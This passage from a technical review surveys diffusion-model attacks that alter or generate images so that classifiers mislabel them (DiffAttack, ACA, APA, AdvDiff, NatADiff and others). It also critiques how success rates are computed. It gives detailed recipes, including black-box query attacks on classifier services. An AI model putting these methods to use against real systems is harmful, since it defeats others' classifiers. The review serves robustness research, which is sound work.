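Chen and colleagues use the class name as the prompt, average its map over all the denoising steps, and make the variance of the averaged map as small as possible. If a map with four positions has the values 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, its variance is 0.0675. If every value is 0.25, the variance is zero, and the word is linked equally to every part of the picture. They reason that a model that can locate a pineapple has in effect learned to recognise one, so a change that breaks the link might also confuse classifiers the attacker has never seen.

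The evidence for the cross-attention term is modest. Chen and colleagues made pictures to fool Inception v3 and measured the average accuracy of ten other classifiers on them. Accuracy was 70.0% when the attack had no prompt, 66.5% with a prompt, and 65.4% with both the prompt and the cross-attention term, so the prompt helped more than the term did. A version without the diffusion model, which changed the pixels directly within a budget of 16/255, left accuracy at 74.5%. Using the diffusion model without a prompt therefore lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, more than adding either the prompt or the term did.

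The other term is meant to keep the picture inconspicuous. Self-attention links each position in the image with every other position, and its maps follow the outlines and arrangement of the scene. DiffAttack keeps an untouched copy of the inverted latent, denoises it as well, and penalises the squared difference between the two sets of self-attention maps at every step. The full loss is

L = 10 · L_attack + 10,000 · L_transfer + 100 · L_structure,

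where L_transfer is the variance and L_structure is the self-attention difference. The variance is usually a tiny number, which is probably why its weight is so large. DiffAttack has no pixel or LPIPS term. It holds the layout in place and leaves colours and textures freer to move.

Before the attack starts, Chen and colleagues also improve the reconstruction. Stable Diffusion strengthens the effect of a prompt by comparing the noise it predicts given the prompt with the noise it predicts given an empty one. This makes the sampler deviate from the path the inversion took, so they adjust the numbers that represent the empty prompt until the sampler reproduces the photograph well. The table shows how each safeguard affects LPIPS, again for pictures made against Inception v3.

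| Inversion depth | Self-attention term | Improved reconstruction | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 steps | No | No | 0.372 |
| 5 of 20 steps | No | No | 0.142 |
| 5 of 20 steps | Yes | No | 0.131 |
| 5 of 20 steps | Yes | Yes | 0.126 |

Going less deep accounts for more than 90% of the total reduction. The self-attention term, the more inventive part of the method, contributes 0.011.

Chen and colleagues describe the changes as large patterns that follow the content of the picture, whereas pixel attacks leave fine noise. In their main example, the largest change to a colour value is 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.063 for the pixel attacks beside it.

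Chen and colleagues acknowledge that DiffAttack distorts some photographs a lot. They tried using the cross-attention map as a mask, so that the attack could change the object but not the background. This roughly halved LPIPS, to about 0.065, and better preserved the lettering on a hot-air balloon. But the average accuracy of the other classifiers rose back to between 73% and 77%, which removed most of the attack's advantage. They infer that classifiers also rely on the background. They left the mask out and instead use a weaker inversion for photographs that come out badly distorted.

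They also tried changing the prompt instead of the latent. They replaced the name of the correct class with the class the surrogate ranked second, then optimised the text representation from there. The pictures stayed closer to the originals, with an LPIPS of 0.108, and fooled the surrogate about as often, but other classifiers still labelled 80.1% of them correctly. The team attributes this to text acting on the whole scene and giving little control over any local area.

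### Why the gradient is expensive

DiffAttack needs about 14 GB of graphics memory and 29.9 seconds to alter one 224×224-pixel picture on an RTX 3090 graphics card. DI-FGSM, a pixel attack in the same comparison, needs about 0.3 GB and 0.2 seconds. At DiffAttack's speed, the standard test set of 1,000 photographs takes a little over eight hours. Better software reduced the time to about 24 seconds per picture, and a newer card reduced it to under 18.

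Memory is the harder problem. To find how a change in δ affects the classifier, the computer has to trace the calculation backwards through the decoder and every denoising step. It usually does this by storing each step's intermediate results on the way forward. Each denoising step is a full pass through a very large network, so memory use grows roughly in proportion to τ. Chen and colleagues saved about 2 GB by cutting the inversion from 5 steps to 4. If every step uses that much, going back through 50 steps would take around 100 GB.

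An attacker can deal with this by staying shallow, as DiffAttack does, or by finding a cheaper gradient. ACA uses a cheaper gradient.

### ACA

Zhaoyu Chen, Li and colleagues (a different group from the one behind DiffAttack) proposed ACA in *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (2023). ACA inverts the photograph all the way to the end of the schedule, producing a latent z_T that is close to pure noise. The full series of denoising steps turns z_T back into a picture. The attacker then searches near z_T for a latent whose picture fools the surrogate. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how ACA works and builds on it.

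Researchers often describe this as a search along the image manifold, the tiny share of all possible pixel grids that look like photographs. A trained diffusion model turns nearly any typical z_T into a picture on or near the manifold. The attacker can therefore change z_T to get another plausible picture, and shapes, colours and textures can all change together.

ACA relies mainly on this property to keep its pictures inconspicuous. This is a reasonable way to make them realistic, but it does little to keep them close to the original photograph. According to Jiang and colleagues, ACA disrupts the original's structure. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Pan and colleagues measured an LPIPS of 0.378 for ACA and 0.137 for DiffAttack, about as expected from the difference in depth.

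The exact gradient of the loss with respect to z_T follows from the chain rule:

∇L at z_T = Jᵀ · (∇L at z̄₀).

Here z̄₀ is the clean latent at the end of denoising, and J is a large table that says how each value in z̄₀ responds to each value in z_T. Computing the effect of J is what takes all the memory. ACA's skip gradient replaces it with a single constant ρ:

∇L at z_T ≈ ρ · (∇L at z̄₀).

The attacker runs every denoising step forwards without storing intermediate results. They work out how the clean latent should change to fool the surrogate, then make the corresponding change to the noisy latent. This would be exact if raising one value of z_T raised only the value at the same position in z̄₀, and in proportion. The denoising network mixes information from distant parts of the picture at every step, so the approximation must be crude, but it only has to be right often enough for the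 attack to make progress.

The update is also forgiving about scale. ACA accumulates gradients over successive rounds as momentum. In the version that Jiang and colleagues adapt from it, each gradient is first divided by its own size, and the latent then moves by a fixed amount in the direction of the sign:

m ← m + g / ‖g‖₁, z_T ← z_T + μ · sign(m).

Under this rule any positive ρ cancels out. The skip gradient has to supply the right directions, and the sizes don't matter.

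### Separating likeness from attack strength

Jiang and colleagues argue against using a single loss with two parts, because the parts conflict. The easiest way to fool a classifier is usually to damage the picture, and if the attacker weights the terms badly, the search does exactly that. They call this reward hacking, which means raising a score by means that defeat its purpose. They also point out that z_T, the latent at full noise, is very sensitive. The model nearly reproduces the photograph when z_T is unperturbed, but adding a little noise to it can give a noticeably different picture.

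Their method, APA, deals with likeness first. It uses LoRA, a technique that adds a small number of trainable weights to a network and leaves the original ones alone. For each photograph, APA trains these weights to reduce

the average of ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖² over random steps t and random noise ε,

where c is the text prompt. This is the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model, except that the training set is one picture. The network partly memorises the photograph and then tends to return something close to it even when the latent has been disturbed. Jiang and colleagues chose LoRA because retraining the whole network on one image is slow and can harm the quality of its output.

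APA then uses the adjusted network for the attack. It updates z_T in ten steps of 0.04, keeping every value within 0.4 of where it started. This limit applies to the latent, not the pixels. APA also nudges the last ten denoising steps directly with the surrogate's gradient. To avoid fitting the surrogate too closely, it averages the gradient over intermediate versions of the picture, with random resizing, padding and brightness changes.

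To test the two-stage design, the team built a one-stage version that penalized the distance between the original latent and the final one. Raising the penalty's weight made the pictures more similar to the originals, but the attacks transferred less well to other classifiers. The two-stage version balanced similarity and transfer better than the one-stage version did at any weight they tried.

APA changes the photograph less than ACA does, but the improvement is limited. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Jiang and colleagues report an LPIPS of 0.37 for ACA and of 0.25 and 0.23 for the two main versions of APA. They describe APA's changes as subtle and mostly in the background. They also measured SSIM, a structural similarity score that equals 1 for identical pictures. For APA, it was 0.85 after the first stage, before the attack, and 0.67 or 0.69 after the attack, compared with 0.61 for ACA.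 Passing the photograph through the model therefore causes part of the difference from the original, and the attack adds about as much again.

The two versions of APA compute the gradient differently. One uses ACA's skip gradient with 50 steps. The other uses gradient checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the rest. This gives the true gradient but takes longer, so this version uses only 10 steps. It transferred better by 11.9 percentage points on average. Jiang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the more precise gradient, which is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause because the number of steps also changed.

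A third version optimises the numerical representation of the prompt instead of the latent. Its edits stayed close to the photograph, with an LPIPS of only 0.09, but transferred to other classifiers much less well than those of the checkpointing version it builds on. Chen and colleagues had found the same pattern when they changed DiffAttack's prompt.

### Text guidance and latent mapping

Pan and colleagues class VENOM (Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao, 2025) as text-guided generation, in which the prompt has a larger part in deciding what the picture shows. A prompt can keep a picture recognisable as a member of its class, but a few words cannot specify the details of one photograph. In the comparison by Pan and colleagues, VENOM's LPIPS was between 0.169 and 0.214, depending on the surrogate. Its images were further from the originals than DiffAttack's but much closer than ACA's.

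DiffAdvMAP (Zhengzhao Pan, Chen and Zhang, 2025) works through a mapping in latent space, according to Pan and colleagues. It relies on that mapping and the underlying diffusion model to keep its images natural. Its LPIPS in the same comparison was between 0.131 and 0.139, almost the same as DiffAttack's.

Pan and colleagues, who are presenting a rival method, judge that the pictures from VENOM, DiffAdvMAP, DiffAttack and ACA all look too sharp. In one of their examples, a steamed bun has an unnaturally crisp surface. Readers can check this judgement against the pictures.

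### Dropping the denoising steps

Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, remove the most expensive part of the recipe. They keep Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and discard the diffusion process. There is no inversion and no denoising. The attacker encodes the photograph, adjusts the clean latent z, and decodes it. The loss is

L(z) = −average CE(f(t(x_adv)), y) + λ · average of max(|x_adv,i − xᵢ| − ε, 0).

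The first average is over random transformations t, which resize the picture to between 224 and 288 pixels, vary the interpolation method, and crop it with a shift of up to 8 pixels. A change that fools the surrogate at only one size or position therefore barely improves the loss. This matters because the decoder works at 256 pixels and most classifiers take 224, so the picture usually has to be resized.

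The second average runs over all the colour values and is meant to keep the change inconspicuous. A value that has moved by no more than ε = 16/255 contributes zero, and one that has moved by 20/255 contributes 4/255. Shaar and colleagues say they don't clip the pixel changes to ε, as PGD does, because clipping and then re-encoding would spoil the latent, and no limit on the latent corresponds neatly to a limit on the pixels.

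This makes the Latent Transfer Attack a borderline case of an unrestricted attack. It has a pixel budget of 16/255, four times the customary 4/255, but a penalty enforces it instead of a hard limit. Because the penalty is an average over nearly 200,000 values, a few large changes in one spot increase it very little.

The picture changes in smooth patches with little fine noise, because the decoder spreads each value of the latent over an area of the image. Some fine artefacts still build up over the 150 updates, so every tenth update the attack blurs the difference between the current latent and the original one with a 3-by-3 filter. Evaluating four transformed copies of the picture at each update adds computation, but the attack never has to compute a gradient through the denoising network. In the authors' own tests, the attack transferred to other classifiers considerably better than DiffAttack.

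### A reversible chain and low frequencies

IDATA, an attack by Pan and colleagues that appeared in August 2026, keeps the denoising steps and tries to reduce the memory they need. It recomputes intermediate results when it needs them instead of storing them. Ordinary DDIM steps don't allow this because their inversion is only approximate.

IDATA gets round the problem with two copies of the latent, v and w, which it updates in turn. The idea comes from EDICT, an earlier method for exact inversion. A denoising step first computes

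v′ = a · v + b · ε̂(w),
w′ = a · w + b · ε̂(v′).

The step can be reversed exactly from v′ and w′ alone. The network first computes ε̂(v′), which gives w = (w′ − b · ε̂(v′)) / a. It then computes ε̂(w), which gives v = (v′ − b · ε̂(w)) / a. After each step, IDATA also blends the two copies, with a weight of 0.93 on one and 0.07 on the other, and this blending can be undone too.

To compute the gradient, the backward pass reconstructs each earlier state from the later one and then discards it, so the memory needed for the denoising chain no longer depends on the number of steps. This takes more computation than DDIM, because each step needs two noise predictions instead of one and the backward pass repeats them.

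The other component of IDATA restricts δ to the coarse structure of the latent. A Haar wavelet transform splits the latent into a coarse version at half the resolution and three sets of fine differences. IDATA adds δ only to the coarse version and then recombines the parts, so the four latent values in each 2-by-2 block shift by the same amount. Each latent value corresponds to 8 by 8 pixels, so the smallest area the attack can change directly is about 16 by 16 pixels. This limit applies strictly only to the latent, because the 20 denoising steps that follow can still add finer detail to the picture.

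Pan and colleagues chose low frequencies because, in partly noisy latents, these carry the overall structure and the shapes of objects, while the high frequencies soon become meaningless. When they let δ act on all frequencies or only on the high ones, the pictures had grainy artefacts. With low frequencies only, the changes were smoother and followed the objects. The LPIPS term in the loss also discourages visible changes. Pan and colleagues state no limit on δ, but 20 updates of 0.01 cannot move any of its values by more than 0.2.

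The table shows what each component contributes.

| Reversible chain | Low frequencies only | Average transfer success | LPIPS | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.1% | 0.162 | 37.9 GB |
| No | Yes | 64.4% | 0.143 | 37.9 GB |
| Yes | No | 67.3% | 0.159 | 13.1 GB |
| Yes | Yes | 65.0% | 0.138 | 13.1 GB |

As Pan and colleagues say, the reversible chain cuts peak memory by about two-thirds without reducing the attack's transfer. IDATA can go back through 20 steps in slightly less memory than DiffAttack needed for 5, although the two teams measured memory separately. The ordinary chain needs 37.9 GB, which would not fit on the 24 GB card that Chen and colleagues used.

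The case for restricting changes to low frequencies is weaker. Pan and colleagues present the restriction as a way to improve transfer while keeping the change hard to see. In their table it lowers LPIPS but also lowers transfer success, by 2.7 points without the reversible chain and by 2.3 points with it. Combining the restriction with a deeper inversion or larger updates might give higher transfer success than the unrestricted attack at the same LPIPS, but the table doesn't include that comparison.

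## Attacks that steer diffusion sampling towards a wrong prediction

In most of the diffusion attacks described so far, the attacker changes one latent, runs all the denoising steps, checks the classifier's output and repeats. A second family of attacks changes the sampler instead. At every denoising step, the attacker adds a small push towards a wrong label, and later steps tend to remove whatever looks out of place. The gradient for each push passes through at most one denoising step, so these attacks need much less memory. The attacker can also start from pure noise rather than a photograph.

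### Guidance from Bayes' rule

A diffusion sampler moves a noisy image towards images that the model considers more probable. The direction it needs is the gradient of the log-probability, known as the score, and the noise prediction supplies it:

∇ log p(zₜ | y) = −ε̂ / √(1 − ᾱₜ).

Here y is the class that the picture should show. The minus sign is there because removing noise makes an image more probable.

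The attacker wants images of class y to which the classifier f gives a wrong label ỹ. By Bayes' rule,

p(zₜ | y, ỹ) = p(zₜ | y) · p(ỹ | zₜ, y) / p(ỹ | y).

Now take logarithms, and then the gradient with respect to zₜ. The denominator doesn't contain zₜ, so it drops out. The classifier sees only the image and not the class the attacker had in mind, so p(ỹ | zₜ, y) becomes p_f(ỹ | zₜ), the classifier's confidence in the wrong label. This leaves

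∇ log p(zₜ | y, ỹ) = ∇ log p(zₜ | y) + s · ∇ log p_f(ỹ | zₜ),

with s = 1. In practice attackers set s to whatever works. The sampler then runs as usual, with ε̂ − s · √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ∇ log p_f(ỹ | zₜ) in place of ε̂.

The derivation is only approximate. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025), an attack of this kind, notes that the formula assumes the intended class and the label the finished picture will get are independent once the noisy image is known. But at a noisy step, the intended class still carries information about that label. The paper also notes that strengthened guidance no longer follows a valid diffusion process, so the sampler is no longer guaranteed to converge. The same is true of ordinary guided image generation, where the pictures often get better anyway.

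To see what s does, suppose a single number u describes each picture in a class, and the model draws u from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The classifier mislabels pictures with u above 2, and its log-confidence in the wrong label rises by 1 for each unit of u. Guidance then moves the centre of the bell curve from 0 to s without changing its shape, because the guided density is proportional to exp(−u²/2 + s·u).

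| s | Share of pictures misclassified | Probability density of the average picture, relative to the most typical one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 1 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.61 |
| 2 | 50.0% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 84.1% | 0.011 |
| 4 | 97.7% | 0.0003 |

Going from s = 2 to s = 3 raises the success rate by 34 percentage points and makes the average picture about 12 times less probable. The next step adds only 14 points and makes the picture 33 times less probable. This trade-off is less severe with real classifiers, because the gradient of the log-confidence shrinks once the classifier is nearly certain of the wrong label.

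On ImageNet classes, Collins and colleagues found that raising s from 20 to 200 increased the success rate against ResNet-50 from 38% to 96% but worsened FID from 233 to 319. They generated only 50 pictures per setting, far too few for a reliable FID, and attributed its rise mainly to a loss of variety. Against ViT-H, a large transformer, the Inception Score also fell, from 3.9 to 2.9. They took this as a sign that strong guidance can make pictures look less natural.

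### AdvDiff guides the steps and the starting noise

AdvDiff, by Dai and colleagues, is close to a direct use of the formula. After each ordinary denoising step, the attacker applies

zₜ₋₁ ← zₜ₋₁ + s · σₜ² · ∇ log p_f(ỹ | zₜ₋₁),

where σₜ² is the variance of the random noise that the sampler adds at that step. (DDIM adds no noise, so it needs a separate version of the rule.) The classifier learned from clean photographs, and early in the process it receives something close to static. Dai and colleagues found that guidance had little effect there, and suggest training a separate classifier on noisy images.

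Their second technique changes the starting noise. The attacker generates a complete picture z₀, asks the classifier about it, and updates the noise for the next round:

z_T ← z_T + a · σ̄_T² · ∇ log p_f(ỹ | z₀).

The attacker takes the gradient from the finished picture but adds it to the noise, as if each value in the noise controlled the matching value in the picture. ACA's skip gradient takes the same shortcut. On ImageNet, the attack ran for five rounds with s = 0.7 and a = 0.5. The guidance at each step often succeeded by itself, so Dai and colleagues kept the number of rounds low to protect picture quality.

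They tested one version that pushes towards a chosen wrong label and another that accepts any wrong label. Both attack ResNet50.

| | Chosen label | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Success, no defence | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Success, adversarially trained | 92.4% | 94.5% |
| Success, DiffPure | 41.6% | 75.2% |
| Transfer to ResNet-152 | 20.5% | 52.0% |
| Transfer to ViT-B | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| FID (12.3 without an attack) | 16.2 | 22.8 |
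| LPIPS | 0.03 | 0.14 |

Making a picture takes 9 to 10 seconds, about a third of the time Dai and colleagues measured for DiffAttack. The version with a chosen label produces better pictures but transfers worse than their BigGAN baseline. The other version transfers better than BigGAN and gets past DiffPure much more often, but it changes the pictures more.

Collins and colleagues explain this pattern by arguing that an ordinary classifier's gradient leads to the nearest misclassified image, which is usually very close to a correctly classified one. Guidance by this gradient would then add an ordinary small perturbation to a generated picture. Dai and colleagues instead describe their attack as combining features of the wrong class with those of the right one. Their LPIPS of 0.03 fits the Collins explanation better if, as seems likely, it compares each picture with the one that the same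 noise would have produced without the attack.

### AdvDiffuser attacks each step and protects the object

*AdvDiffuser*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, adds a small PGD attack to every denoising step. After the sampler removes some noise, PGD changes the pixels to raise the classifier's loss. The attack keeps the Euclidean length of this change below the noise level of that step. If the classifier is already wrong, the attack skips PGD at that step. The changes from PGD can add up across steps, so the limit on each step does not limit the final image in the same way.

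The sampler can do this from pure noise. To alter a photograph, the attacker also needs a mask, which comes from Grad-CAM, a method that estimates how much each region of an image contributes to the classifier's answer. The mask m runs from 0 (irrelevant) to 1 (essential to the correct class), and each step ends with

xₜ₋₁ = m · (the photograph with noise added) + (1 − m) · (the attacked picture).

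Where m is near 1, the photograph repeatedly overwrites the attack, so the changes collect in the background and other regions that contributed little to the correct answer. The mask protects the regions the classifier relies on, which are often, but not necessarily, the object. DiffAttack lost most of its advantage on other classifiers when it was tested with a mask. AdvDiffuser depends less on this advantage because it uses the gradients of the classifier it attacks.

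On ImageNet photographs, AdvDiffuser cut the accuracy of three adversarially trained classifiers to 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.6%. The strongest known attacks within a per-pixel change limit of 4/255 had left their accuracy between 29.2% and 38.1%. LPIPS was 0.05 for all three, and 0.03 against an ordinary classifier. The attack can require a lot of computation, as ImageNet pictures took 400 denoising steps with up to 25 PGD updates per step.

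Dai and colleagues wrote their own implementation of AdvDiffuser and measured an LPIPS of 0.21 for it against an ordinary ResNet50. They attribute this to its PGD steps, which they say disturb the sampling process. The sevenfold gap between the two measurements of this attack more likely reflects different settings or starting images, so it is weak evidence that PGD steps are worse than guidance.

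Chen, Gao and colleagues also generated faces from noise to fool the CelebA gender classifier that Song and colleagues had attacked. They report 99.1% success and an FID of 8.4, compared with 91.1% and 15.6 for the GAN attack. The 91.1% matches the rate that Song and colleagues obtained by having people check the labels, so the two success rates may have been measured differently.

They then used the attack for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Training against one kind of attack, perceptual or norm-bounded, again gave little protection against the other. Under a perceptual attack, a classifier trained on altered photographs kept 35.6% accuracy, while one trained against norm-bounded attacks fell to zero. Under an ordinary norm-bounded attack, the first kept only 7.8% and the second 38.6%.

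Diff-PGD, a 2023 attack by Xue, Araujo and colleagues, is the closest to ordinary PGD. The attacker takes a gradient step on the pixels, then projects the picture through a diffusion model. This projection pulls the whole picture back towards pictures the model could have generated, whereas PGD's projection limits how much the pixels can change. Projecting through the diffusion model can erase the attack, as DiffPure does on purpose, so the changes that remain are those the model preserves as part of the picture.

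### Multiplying two densities

AdvPP, by Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2024), starts from a photograph and states the goal as a probability density. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, set it out as

p_adv(x) ∝ p_vic(x) · p_dis(x).

The victim density p_vic is proportional to p_f(ỹ | x)^c, so it is high for images that the classifier gives the wrong label. The distance density p_dis is high for images close to the photograph. The formula multiplies the two densities, so an image needs a reasonably high score on both. A score of 0.9 on the first and 0.01 on the second gives a product of 0.009, while 0.5 on both gives 0.25.

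A pixel distance in p_dis would bring back the norm. AdvPP instead uses a diffusion model that reconstructs the original, so images count as close if they keep the original's meaning. Sampling from the product then comes down to an ordinary denoising step with its mean shifted by

(c / T) · σₜ² · ∇ log p_f(ỹ | ẑ₀),

where T is the number of steps and ẑ₀ is the model's current estimate of the clean image. This has the same form as AdvDiff's guidance, with c/T in place of s. What AdvPP changes is the other half of the formula: AdvDiff's model can generate any picture of the class, while AdvPP's model is tied to one photograph. Using ẑ₀ also spares the classifier from having to label static.

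ScoreAdv (2025) needs no extra training either, and ties its pictures to a reference by injecting that image during sampling.

### Replacing the gradient with queries

All the rules so far need the gradient of p_f, which the owner of a classifier rarely gives out. Chen, Cheng and colleagues estimate it from the probabilities that the victim returns. Write S(z) for the log-probability of the wrong label when the victim sees the picture decoded from z. Their most effective version draws q random directions uₖ and computes

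ĝ = (1/q) · Σ uₖ · [S(z + η·uₖ) − S(z)] / η,

where η is a small step size. If a nudge along uₖ makes the wrong label more probable, that direction gets a positive weight, and otherwise a negative one. The attacker then moves z by a fixed amount in the direction of the sign of ĝ, keeping each round of changes within 0.1 of where it began. The wrong label is whichever class the victim currently ranks second, so it can change as the attack proceeds.

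The attack starts from a photograph and inverts it through 5 of 20 steps, as DiffAttack does. It then queries the victim classifier at six points: at the inverted latent and after each of the five denoising steps. A limit of 60 queries per point allows at most 360 queries per picture, and a limit of 120 allows at most 720.

They also tried two ways of changing the prompt. The simpler one adds guidance towards the runner-up class and needs one extra query per step. The other uses 61 extra queries per step to search for a slightly altered version of the original prompt's numerical representation. The table gives average results on 1,000 photographs and 11 victim classifiers. The checkpointing version of APA was the strongest surrogate-based attack in their comparison.

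| Attack | Queries per picture, at most | Accuracy left | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 89.4% | 57.8 |
| APA, from a surrogate | 0 | 17.7% | 72.0 |
| Queries only | 360 | 21.3% | 59.4 |
| Queries only | 720 | 12.1% | 59.6 |
| Queries and altered prompt | 665 | 15.4% | 60.1 |
| Queries and runner-up guidance | 725 | 6.1% | 67.4 |

Querying the victim works well and keeps FID low. The prompt search is less convincing, because using a similar number of queries on the latent alone gave a stronger attack, though the prompt search did help some of the other five search methods the team tried. Runner-up guidance strengthens the attack but clearly worsens FID, and the team acknowledges that it can introduce features of the competing class. Without the queried changes to the latent, it had almost no effect, leaving ResNet-50's accuracy at 85.2%.

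The attack does not depend on how the victim was trained. On four adversarially trained classifiers, it reduced average accuracy to 9.6% after at most 720 queries, without any change to the prompt, while APA reduced it to 16.5%. An attacker with a surrogate never has to query the victim, though, so the two kinds of attack suit different situations. At the $0.001 per query that Na and colleagues paid, 720 queries would cost $0.72, but the service would have to return probabilities, not just a label.

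To attack services that return only a label, Chen, Cheng and colleagues adapted Latent-HSJA to their diffusion model. After 7,200 queries, ResNet-50's accuracy was still 45.2%. The attack produces images just inside the boundary of the wrong class, and many returned to their correct label when the team saved them as ordinary 8-bit files.

The same paper has the most direct comparison between attacking every step and optimising one latent. The single-latent attack used all 360 queries on the inverted latent, running the remaining denoising steps before each query. It reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 34.5%, compared with 21.8% for the stepwise attack, and took 39.8 seconds per picture instead of 6.4. But the stepwise attack can move the latent further in total because its limit applies afresh at each step. With a larger limit, the single-latent attack matched the stepwise attack in accuracy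 and FID but still took over four times as long, which suggests that the advantage of attacking every step is speed.

### What the starting point lets people check

AdvPP, Diff-PGD and the query attack start from a photograph, and AdvDiffuser can too. When an attack starts from a photograph, the correct label is known in advance. People can compare the original and altered versions side by side, or rate a mixture of altered and untouched photographs without knowing which is which.

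AdvDiff and NatADiff start from noise, as does AdvDiffuser when it has no reference photograph. So, as with the GAN pictures, people have to say what each picture shows before anyone can tell whether the classifier is wrong. People can also judge whether a batch of pictures looks real, but a low rating could be due to the generator rather than the attack. To separate the two, a study would also need pictures generated from the same noise with the attack's guidance turned off.

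### NatADiff and pictures with two labels

NatADiff steers sampling towards the border between two classes. Collins and colleagues took the idea from ordinary photographs that classifiers get wrong. In one, ResNet-50 labels a school bus a snowplough, apparently because it has learned to treat snowbanks like those beside the road as a cue for snowploughs. NatADiff tries to generate pictures of the right class that contain such cues from the wrong one.

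It does this mainly through the text prompt. Write ε̂(∅) for the noise prediction with an empty prompt. The attack replaces the usual prediction with

ε̂(∅) + (1 − μ) · ω · [ε̂(y) − ε̂(∅)] + μ · ρ · [ε̂(ỹ and y) − ε̂(∅)].

The first bracket points towards pictures of the intended class, such as a burger. The second uses a prompt that names both classes, such as "banana and burger". With the paper's settings of ω = ρ = 7.5 and μ = 0.2, the first bracket has a weight of 6.0 and the second has a weight of 1.5.

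The attack then adds classifier guidance, with two changes meant to stop it from finding tiny perturbations. It decodes the estimated clean image and averages the classifier's outputs over several transformed copies, and it scales the gradient to length 1 so that only s determines how far the guidance moves the sample. During part of the process, it also adds noise back and repeats steps so that the model can repair damage. If the classifier does not give the finished picture the chosen wrong label, the attack increases s and tries again, up to five attempts in total. One picture takes about 103 seconds.

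With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and randomly chosen wrong labels, NatADiff fooled the surrogate 96.9% of the time and eight other classifiers 51.8% of the time on average. ACA averaged 49.6% on those eight. When the target was instead the wrong class whose name is closest in meaning to the right one, NatADiff's average rose to 64.3%. Most of its lead over ACA therefore comes from targeting similar classes, which people also find hardest to tell apart.

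Some of these errors may have nothing to do with the attack. When Collins and colleagues ran plain classifier guidance towards random labels with ViT-H as the surrogate, each of the eight other classifiers mislabelled between 32% and 36% of the pictures. Such similar error rates across very different networks suggest that many pictures did not clearly show the intended class to begin with. The prompt was just the class name, which can be ambiguous, as with ImageNet's two "crane" classes, a bird and a machine. The main results include an error rate of 5.7% for untouched photographs, but no error rate for pictures generated without an attack.

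The team varied μ with random wrong labels and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The average success in the table includes the surrogate itself.

| μ | Success on surrogate | Average over nine classifiers | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 95.2% | 52.1% | 26.1 | 67.7 |
| 0.1 | 95.4% | 53.4% | 26.6 | 63.6 |
| 0.2 | 96.9% | 56.8% | 26.0 | 66.5 |
| 0.3 | 97.4% | 60.1% | 27.6 | 63.8 |
| 0.4 | 98.5% | 65.1% | 28.9 | 63.4 |
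| 0.5 | 98.5% | 69.5% | 32.0 | 61.7 |

At the chosen setting of 0.2, boundary guidance adds 4.7 points to the average. The transformed copies add more, since removing them lowers the average by 8.1 points.

Although a μ of 0.5 scores best on these numbers, Collins and colleagues chose 0.2 after inspecting the pictures by eye. Large values sometimes put both the intended object and the wrong one in the image, and sometimes replaced the intended object with the wrong one. They found neither fault at 0.2. Such pictures can still count as successes in the table, and the image scores don't reflect the problem because a picture of the wrong object can still be clean. The team also acknowledges that visible damage inflated the success of its random-label attack on ViT-H.

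Pictures that contain both objects are harder to judge than pictures that have changed class. If a picture shows a burger beside a banana, both labels are correct, as with the ski and the alp. Under Song and colleagues' definition, the picture is adversarial if most workers answer "burger", while Brown and colleagues' rule would exclude it as ambiguous.

Images that contain cues of an object without the whole object are even harder to judge. A burger with a yellow, curved bun contains no banana, and few people would hesitate to call it a burger, so it fairly counts as a successful attack. As the bun gets more like a banana, people will start to disagree, and no single value of μ marks that point. Collins and colleagues found that the best value seemed to differ between pairs of classes. They also plotted the images by ResNet-50's internal features and found them in clusters between the two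 classes, but this shows where the border lies for the classifier, not for people.

A stricter test would ask judges separately whether the intended class is present and whether the wrong class is absent, and count only pictures that pass both checks. This would work for burgers and bananas, but less well for the similar classes on which NatADiff got its best results. Some of those are closely related dog breeds, and most people could not answer either question about them.

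## What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempted images that the victim model mislabels. DiffAttack's rate is 96.8% in one comparison and 45.2% in another. The two teams attacked different classifiers, started from different photographs and counted different images.

### Which images count

Jiang and colleagues calculate an attack's success rate as the percentage of attacked images that the classifier mislabels, so 690 errors on 1,000 altered photographs give a rate of 69%. But classifiers also mislabel unaltered photographs. Pan and colleagues ran eleven standard classifiers on a widely used set of 1,000 photographs that fit ImageNet's classes, and the average error before any attack was 10.6%. An attack that changed nothing would therefore have an average success rate of 10.6%, and 23.5% against Mixer-L, the least accurate of the eleven. Papers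 that report accuracy after an attack have the same problem, because that accuracy is 100% minus this success rate.

Fazlija and colleagues avoid this by counting only photographs that the victim first gets right. A reader can make roughly the same correction to a raw rate. If r is the raw rate, e is the error on untouched photographs, and every photograph that was already wrong stays wrong, the rate on the remaining photographs is

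(r − e) / (1 − e).

DiffAttack's images made on ResNet-50 have a raw success rate of 69.0% on Inception v3, which already misclassifies 19.5% of the untouched photographs. Per 1,000 photographs, that is 690 mistakes after the attack and 195 before it. If all 195 original mistakes remain, the attack caused the other 495, which is 61.5% of the 805 photographs first classified correctly. This is the lowest rate the two figures allow. If the attack corrected all 195, it caused all 690 mistakes, and the rate is 85.7%. The true rate is probably close to 61.5%, since an attack that pushes images away from their correct label will seldom fix a wrong one.

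Correcting for the photographs a classifier already gets wrong also brings different papers' results closer together. ACA's pictures, again made on ResNet-50, fooled Inception v3 69.4% of the time according to Pan and colleagues and 61.6% according to Jiang and colleagues. Both teams say they used the standard 1,000-image set, but Inception v3 got 19.5% of the untouched photographs wrong in the first paper and 4.8% in the second. Image size may explain the difference, because Pan and colleagues shrank everything to 224 pixels and Inception v3 normally takes 299. After the correction, the two rates are 62.0% and 59.7%.

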